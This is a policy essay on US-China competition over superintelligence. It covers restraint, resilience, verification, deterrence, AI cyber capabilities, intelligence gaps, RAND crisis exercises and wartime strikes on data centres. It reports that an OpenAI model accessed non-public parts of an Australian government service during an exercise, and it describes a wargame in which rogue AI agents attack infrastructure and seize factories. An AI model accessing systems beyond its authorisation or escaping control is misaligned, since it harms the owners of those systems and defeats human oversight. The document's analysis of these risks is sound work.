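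Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. They describe three dangers of a race: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or everyone might lose control of the AI. They are especially worried about nuclear weapons. AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could disagree about which was stronger. A state that thought it was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on AI safety both with China and on its own. It could start its own work without waiting for an agreement.

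### Promising not to crush the loser

The United States might end up far ahead in AI whether or not it tried to. It could then try to convince other countries that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling". The United States could keep building advanced AI under this kind of restraint, but it would need to make a promise about how it will behave afterwards and give other countries a reason to believe it.

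The obvious objection is that a state can fake restraint. Suppose that an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating China and lose 20 in reputation by breaking a public promise not to. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. Since a peaceful government would make the same promise, China would learn nothing from hearing it. The promise would be informative only if the government stood to lose more than 100 by breaking it, and Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties come close to that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other countries can usually hold a state to its word because it will need their cooperation later, but a state that dominated them might not need it.

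Even a sincere promise might not last. A government that behaves well now may stop once its rivals can no longer resist it, and a new president may have other aims.

Patell and Guest's strongest reply is that the United States could go beyond promises and give up the ability to trample others, or at least make it very difficult. They call such steps foreclosure guarantees. The measures they consider for demonstrating restraint include:

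- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how AI models should behave;
- hardware mechanisms to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities;
- changes to who may work with the most powerful systems, how officials may use them, and who holds the power to go to war.

A model spec alone would not reassure China much, because whoever controls the model can retrain it. Hardware limits would be harder to reverse, but China would need a way to check that they worked and that no unrestricted system existed elsewhere. Some of the more ambitious ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet.

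The second reply is that China might not need complete reassurance. It cannot be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to trample China. Suppose China puts these chances at 70%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the ones before it. The overall chance of being trampled is then about 45%. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 40%, the overall chance would fall to about 22%. That could prevent an attack by a government that would act only if the chance were above, say, 30%. The reassurance also only has to last until China catches up or finds another source of strength.

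Even if the United States kept its promise not to threaten China's survival, it could still use superintelligence to dictate terms on trade or Taiwan. Fear of such terms can be enough to make a declining state attack. To remove that motive, the United States would also have to share some of the gains from superintelligence or accept limits on how hard it bargained.

American companies would also have to be part of any reassurance. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at Go, as evidence of American state power. China may therefore judge American intentions partly by what Anthropic and OpenAI do. Patell and Guest argue that the purpose of such assurances is to protect the United States from a war, which is their answer to Americans who will object that their country owes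 its adversaries none. They add that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability during the Cold War when it could have sought a better chance of winning.

### Riding out the transition

Resilience requires less trust than restraint, because a state can protect itself whatever its rival intends. In nuclear strategy, a state whose forces can ride out an attack and still hit back has no need to fire first in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

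Mazarr calls a similar approach "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare the whole country for AI-related harm. These preparations would include better cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure, and plans for operating when important systems fail.

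Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Deterrence worked then because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, but MAIM depends on being able to strike first. He therefore proposes hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating parts of the American AI industry. Burdette and Demelash also favour dispersed and hardened data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

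MAIM's supporters reasonably object to heavy protection, because a hardened data centre protects a reckless project as well as a careful one. The defences would also take years to build, and a rival already considering an attack might attack before they were finished. The danger would be smaller if both countries protected their AI at about the same pace and explained what they were doing.

Mazarr's approach also relies on AI improving gradually. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. On that view, terrorists and malfunctioning AI systems are a more pressing danger than a sudden shift in power between states, and states would not reduce that danger by bombing each other's data centres. If he is wrong and one country makes a sudden leap, good cybersecurity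 and backup systems may not be enough.

Resilience could also make a country more competitive. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's net gain from AI is the benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country with slightly worse models could therefore gain more than its rivals if it handled AI failures better.

### Checking, and the risk of losing the lead

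Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to pursue superintelligence and to verify each other's compliance. They argued in December 2024 that this was feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. They think verification has worked in the past under these conditions.

That now looks too optimistic. Frontier companies sell ordinary AI services, and they can use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models. These uses are hard to tell apart from outside a data centre. Inspectors would need inside access, and they might learn things that would help their own government steal the model or sabotage the project.

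Imperfect verification can still work, however, if it catches cheating soon enough for other countries to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting a secret project each month. If the project needs a year to produce a decisive system, inspectors have a 93% chance of finding it in time. If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 49%. The faster AI can improve, the better the inspections have to be, so it would help to agree on them early. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could itself help monitor arms control agreements and enable states to make binding commitments.

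Slowing down could have a disadvantage even if nobody cheats. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability. A slower approach might prolong the period in which nobody knows who is ahead or how much the lead is worth. This is a reason to combine restraint with better information about what each country is doing. It is a weaker reason to race, because the losing country would take little comfort from knowing it had lost.

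A more common objection is that the United States might give up its lead and never get it back. This objection is strongest against a unilateral US pause, because the country's seven-month lead could disappear before it learned whether China would reciprocate. It is much weaker against the proposals from Mazarr and from Frelinger and Mueller, which let the United States continue developing AI. Patell and Guest's version also lets the United States stay ahead, but would require it to give up some of what it could do with the lead.

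During an agreed halt, Chinese developers could absorb what American ones had already discovered, so the gap in knowledge would probably shrink. But the halt would not by itself take away the American laboratories' much larger supply of compute, so if the agreement collapsed after a few months, they could restart with a large advantage. After several years, China might have built enough chips of its own to make the loss of the American lead a serious objection to a halt.

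### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments are now discussing AI regularly, though they have agreed on very little. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. According to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would draw up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

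When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The talks did not cover sales of the most advanced chips, and ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping* noted that both leaders had resisted calls to slow AI down.

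The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had entered a Chinese government system, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents the countries would have to report, or what should happen after a warning.

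*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. China's public summary of their dialogue did not mention this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

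Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that their public positions differed. According to Bessent, their agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions also means that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

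An unwritten promise is easy to deny or reinterpret, so breaking it would do little damage to either leader's reputation. The promise is also limited, because human control could stop a faulty AI from starting a war but would not stop a president from ordering an AI to cripple the other country's power grid. Mazarr would begin with each government promising to leave the other's AI projects alone, which neither has done.

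Competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time this year. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report, cites the *South China Morning Post* as listing AI regulation among the topics. The leaders could usefully put the Shenzhen promise in writing and agree on which incidents each side must report.

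## Would a lead in AI be decisive, and would a rival see it coming?

Racing for superintelligence, sabotaging it and going to war over it all make more sense if a lead in AI could let one country overpower the others. Sabotage and war also depend on whether rivals recognise such a lead in time. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or what it can do, than on what leaders believe about it. Fear that a disarming attack would succeed could cause a war even if the attack would never work.

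### Nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find hidden submarines and launchers and to shoot down any missiles that survive. Fearon, who developed the bargaining theory of war, argues in the same collection that nuclear deterrence would hold. He builds on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of the United States', but it can deter an American invasion as long as some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Thousands of extra American warheads do not change that, and it would not change if AI made the American economy several times larger.

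To undo nuclear deterrence, AI would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them, or intercept nearly all of them afterwards. For a first strike, the attacker would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hit them at about the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance against each weapon.

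In practice the chances would not be independent, because one faulty satellite might save dozens of weapons, and one successful attack on the enemy's communications might disable dozens. More importantly, Fearon argues that nobody could know these chances in advance. No country can rehearse destroying another's nuclear forces, so even a superintelligent planner would have to rely on simulations full of assumptions.

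The defender can also make the problem harder. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining so many sensor readings may be beyond any computer, and that decoys would make it harder still. A country facing better missile defences could build missiles that change course unpredictably, smuggle its bombs in, or deliver them by undersea drone. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

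An attacker who disabled a rival's nuclear command systems with a cyberattack might not need to find every weapon. Fearon replies that a worried government could cut those systems off from outside networks more thoroughly. Any outage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

These countermeasures take time, which weakens Fearon's argument if AI improves within months. A country's existing forces might become vulnerable before it had better ones. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against current forces more likely to succeed, but he doubts that many leaders would take the gamble. Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Missile defences could not stop a bomb hidden in a rival's port, but if the rival found it, that could start a war.

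Deterrence also protects a country better from conquest than from smaller losses. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more has an advantage. Few governments would accept a high risk of nuclear war over tariffs or a distant island. The leader in AI might therefore win many smaller disputes without being able to disarm its rival. If Fearon is right, the prize for winning the AI race is smaller than Aschenbrenner thinks, but a rival could still act early because it fears a long series of bad bargains.

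### Ordinary wars

Most wars do not involve two nuclear powers fighting for survival, so AI could matter a great deal without ending deterrence. In an essay for Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger considers whether AGI might make better and faster decisions than human commanders.

An AI's better decisions would bring fewer easy victories than one might expect, because a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin, even the cleverest opponent will guess correctly only half the time. Brilliant plans can also be gambles, so an AI might choose the best plan available and still lose. When Germany invaded France in 1940, the Allies could have surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes.

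Speed could matter more, for instance if swarms of drones overwhelmed local defences before people could react. But in Ukraine both sides have responded to drones with jamming and netting. Any weapon that works well becomes an obvious target, so an army has to keep replacing it, and factory capacity limits what the army's AI can achieve. Weisiger expects AGI to help modern armies more against badly prepared ones than against each other. Victory in battle might not bring political success. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

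Fearon thinks better surveillance and targeting would probably favour defenders, since attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. He is less certain about cyber conflict. A country that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks might briefly have a large advantage, though he does not know whether this is realistic. He also thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A brief advantage is most useful in a war like that, where the attacker has a limited aim close to home and the result would be hard to reverse.

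### Turning AGI into national power

In his report for CNAS, Stokes describes five ways AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China. It could speed up economic growth, give a country more influence over information, provide new military capabilities, escape its owner's control, or have wider political effects. None of these would automatically make AGI's owner dominant. AGI would add much to a country's power only if it performed particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

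Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms extremely effective. The AI's owner would still need factories, new military units and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. He and Weisiger also doubt that AI propaganda could make a population believe whatever its author wanted. They expect it to make people more suspicious, including of true messages. If AGI escaped control, it might weaken the country that built it before anyone else.

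To be decisive, a lead would also have to last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can reproduce each advance, much as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. It puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, compared with Epoch AI's average of seven.

The value of such a gap depends on how long a government takes to turn a breakthrough into something it can use. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design, build and deploy, and the rival is seven months behind. By the time the leader's weapon is ready, the rival will have had similar AI for 17 months and could have used it to prepare a defence. If the weapon is instead software that takes a week to deploy, the rival will not yet have similar AI when the attack comes. A lead of a few months is therefore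 more likely to be decisive in cyberattacks than in anything that requires factories.

It is also unclear how much China wants AGI. Stokes considers four interpretations of the evidence and concludes that China's approach is a messy mixture of all of them. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. The Wire China found that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate route to it.

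If Chinese leaders share that view, an American lead may seem less threatening to them than American strategists assume. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, learn from its work and then apply the technology better. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories and would have little reason to destroy them. But its view could change quickly if an American system did something its advisers had thought was years away.

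### The network attacks of December 2026

Weisiger thinks cyberattack is the field where AGI could most plausibly far outperform people. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test. The network had separate systems for business, management and research. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that looked for attacks on individual machines. AISI had not planted a way in. Each model began on a computer with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover a scrambled version of the main administrator's password for the research system.

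Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took about 43 hours and cost $429. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

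The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was watching the network and responding. An important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the setup let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they did not have to break in through its outer computers first. But Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or human help might have improved the results.

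Another outside evaluation suggests that alert defenders would make a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A government planning a secret attack would need a model that can both attack networks and avoid detection, and only the first skill had clearly improved since GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on network attack tasks rose from 94% to 100%, while the score on tasks that required avoiding detection went from 51% to 52%.

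For states, the low price may matter as much as the skill. Experts who can do this work by hand are scarce, whereas 10,000 attempts at $168 each would cost about $1.7 million. Many companies, hospitals and local governments are less well protected than Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result "a significant step up" and advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

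Disabling a country would take much more than AISI's test required, since the models only had to obtain one password hash (a scrambled version of the password). An attacker would have to get into many different systems, do serious physical or economic damage, and keep defenders from repairing it. Weisiger points out that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not brought Ukrainian society to a halt. The test makes the "subnuclear dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe more plausible, but it does not show that any country has it.

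OpenAI's safety rules define a level of cyber capability closer to what a state would need. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

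Any advantage from these models may also be short-lived. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks open-weight models may have comparable abilities in 2027. China, other governments and criminals could all use them then. Defenders can use the models too, but a hospital may need months to replace an old system that an attacker can break into in a day.

### The weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

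On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies told the US government and have not published their techniques. They say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

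Governments use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. If only one state knew how to break a common method, it might be able to read a rival's communications or send it false instructions, depending on the method. It could do so without bombing anything or revealing its advantage. This is a more convincing example of how AI might give a state sudden power than most imagined superweapons, because the discovery needs no new factories.

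Outsiders cannot judge how much power these discoveries give the United States, because the companies have not named the methods affected or said how much computing power an attack would need. Nuclear commands should be among the easiest messages to protect. Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes to ordinary encryption. No mathematical discovery can break this protection if each code is as long as the message and the sender uses it only once.

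Two companies also made such discoveries independently, which suggests a third might too. Their statement acknowledges that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Both companies now plan to replace their own systems earlier, in the first half of 2027. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and spies on foreign ones, urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same change.

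The warning reduces any advantage the United States had, because Washington cannot tell every American supplier to replace its cryptography without Beijing hearing about it. A government that finds such a weakness has to choose between protecting its own networks and keeping its rival's exposed, and a country as dependent on computers as the United States has a lot to protect. But the companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so China cannot know how long Washington had the information before it issued the warning.

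### What a rival can see

A government has several ways to follow a rival's AI programme, and each leaves out something important.

| Source of information | What it reveals | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how much computing they can do | What the chips are doing, and work spread across small sites |
| Chip production and sales | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, and better methods that need fewer of them |
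| Public models and test results | What a company is willing to release | Stronger models that it keeps to itself |
| Espionage | Plans, research methods and unreleased models | Projects the spies cannot reach, and whether what they find is genuine |

Satellites and chip counts are most useful for ruling things out. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That estimate might partly reassure an American official worried about a secret Chinese rush to build superintelligence. But it covers only one site, and Epoch AI's highest figure for chips smuggled into China up to 2025 is more than five times its lowest.

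Chip counts also become misleading as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a rate at which the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year. At that rate, a site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity would need about two and a half years, and no new chips, to match what Colossus 2 can do today. The larger site would have improved too, so the gap need not close. But if one side made a major discovery and kept it secret, satellite images would not reveal it.

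In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less infrastructure than American companies used. American officials and developers learned about the model because DeepSeek published it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, notes in AI Frontiers that it surprised many of those developers and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

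Public releases may soon reveal less about how advanced American AI is. According to Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. That might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also prevent Chinese analysts from testing the models themselves. They would have to guess how far ahead the Americans were, and a cautious planner might choose a high estimate.

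Even an exact count of a rival's chips would not show whether they were being used for civilian or military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, think this makes ordinary arms control very difficult. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring special hardware or watermarks that others could verify. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if membership gave access to government contracts. Such a cartel might help with drones and targeting systems, but a laboratory could automate its AI research on the same chips it uses to serve customers.

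### Acting on an uncertain warning

Arnold thinks these gaps are a serious problem for MAIM, which requires states to know when a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. He argues that data centres and chips are poor guides to progress, that a breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it, and that states would have to watch many laboratories at once. Spying could also cause trouble, because a spy who gets far enough into a laboratory to measure its progress can also steal its secrets, and the victim may not be able to tell which the spy came for. Governments might also spread false information to seem further behind than they are.

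American officials could misjudge China's progress in two ways. They might see China buying large numbers of chips and sabotage what was really a new national cloud service, or they might miss an important new design and do nothing until China had superintelligence. Arnold fears that the second mistake would seem so much worse that governments would choose to attack when in doubt. Each government would also know that its rival was thinking this way, which would give it another reason to act first.

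A government's response to a warning that a rival was close to superintelligence would depend heavily on what its officials already believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90% of cases in which the rival was close and in 20% of cases in which it was not. After an alarm, an analyst who had put the chance that the rival was close at 5% should raise it to about 19%, and one who had put it at 30% should raise it to about 66%. If the government would order sabotage at anything above 50%, it would do so if it trusted the second analyst but not if it trusted the first.

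Inspections that cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 2% would raise the two estimates to about 70% and 95%, so both analysts would favour sabotage after an alarm. But innocent projects would set off only a tenth as many alarms. Better information would therefore make attacks on harmless projects rarer and the threat against dangerous ones more believable, and MAIM depends on both.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer part of Arnold's case in their reply to MAIM's critics. They expect a recursion to last months or years, and they think weak security leaves most laboratories open to spies. The original MAIM paper expresses hope that AI will eventually help with verification, but Arnold objects that the tools might not exist until superintelligence is already close.

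Weak security probably gives rivals a fairly good view of American AI. *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου*, a Greek news report from tothemaonline, mentions a recent *Financial Times* article about gaps in Anthropic's and OpenAI's protection against state cyber-espionage. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate, although the models they publish partly make up for this. Both American companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models since finding the cryptographic weaknesses. This should make theft harder, but if it works, Beijing will also know less about what those models can do.

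In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues for faster progress on the grounds that it would shorten this period of uncertainty. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew too little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, it might help leaders avoid mistakes, for instance by showing them how a rival was likely to interpret a blockade.

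The argument relies on governments being able to judge roughly how far others have got from test results, the scale of training and what companies disclose. If they can't, a faster race would leave them just as ignorant, with less time to think. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, adds that competition makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Kreps acknowledges that a country open about its progress could lose out to a secretive one, and suggests small steps that each side can check. AISI's report on Zero Energy is an example of what openness can do, since both Beijing and London could learn from it what GPT-6.2 Astra could achieve.

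### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might respond to such uncertainty by asking them to advise an American president in an imagined crisis. In its Infinite Potential exercises, 10 to 16 players meet for two hours and face a situation that changes halfway through. Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked the government for support, saying it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

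Players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to have more in-house expertise to judge them. They had the same information, but as in the example of the two analysts, their advice depended heavily on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American development. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

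The Robot Insurgency scenario tested what players would do when they did not know who had attacked them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, which began in spring 2025 and had 50 player places, 17 of them filled by current or former government officials. In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had no evidence that clearly identified the attacker.

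In every run, players discussed who was most likely to be responsible, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, especially around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

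A wrong guess could therefore do more harm than waiting. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that terrorists are, and a 30% chance that a rogue AI is. China is the most likely culprit, but there is a 60% chance that mobilising the military against it would be a mistake. Mobilising would also alienate China, whose help the United States would need most if China were not responsible, and might lead it to mobilise in return.

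Players suggested measures that would be useful no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they moved towards more aggressive action, even if it would be disruptive, because another attack was possible. This is worrying because officials in a real crisis would probably not know whether more attacks were coming either.

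In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories. Players in all four runs then wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China. They also wanted ways to counterattack, from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but did not know which would work. The AI did not communicate, so they could only guess at its aims.

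These exercises are better at showing which questions officials would ask than at predicting what they would do. Most of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, nobody played the Chinese government, and the organisers eventually told everyone who was responsible. A real government might wait much longer to find out who was responsible, or get an answer that Beijing did not believe.

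Players in all four runs thought that the United States should set up a private channel to China before such a crisis. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have not publicly agreed on how it would work. Players in one run raised a problem that its designers will have to solve. If a rogue AI has spread through the world's telecommunications, neither government can be sure that a message on an ordinary line really comes from the other.

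## Can an AI project be disabled at a price an attacker would pay?

A government convinced that its rival was close to superintelligence would still have to judge whether an attack could stop the project and what consequences it would have. Until 2026, it would have had little evidence beyond analogies with nuclear reactors. Since March of that year, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all hit data centres from the air. None of the targets was a frontier AI project, but the strikes provide the first real evidence of how data centres fail and how quickly their owners recover.

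### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing on Gulf states that host American forces, and on 1 March its drones hit data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), drones "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage.

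Two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, in calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. About 60 AWS services failed or were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, mentions outages in banking and payments.

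Iran's Revolutionary Guards confirmed that they had targeted Amazon and said they chose its Bahrain site because the US military used it, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. The only losses that can be confirmed are those of Amazon and its ordinary customers.

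In September AWS concluded that it could not recover data and systems that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. It added that most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Connor Martin reports both statements in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, a survey of the wartime attacks published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

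Iran has also threatened a much more important AI site. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its location, which was not public at the time, on a map. OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build the cluster near Abu Dhabi. It is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. Iran has not struck Stargate, but in October its security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

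The attacks and threats seem to have changed the project anyway. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, draws on interviews with six people familiar with the project. The Emirates had planned a single 5-gigawatt campus of 26 square kilometres, but will now probably build a network of sites across the country. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, should go ahead with extra protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how much cost or time the changes would add, so it is unclear whether Iran has delayed the project or only made it harder to hit.

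### Russia and Ukraine hit each other's data centres

Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres in September. The technology site CNews lists strikes that month on several in Kyiv, including those of De Novo, New-Telco and the mobile operator Vodafone. It also lists a strike on a bank's data centre in early October. Russia's Defence Ministry said Ukrainian forces used these sites to process intelligence and communicate. One attack temporarily cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026).

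On 23 September a Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Its president told Stokel-Walker in *Scientific American* that only about one in 20 customers were affected, because the company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

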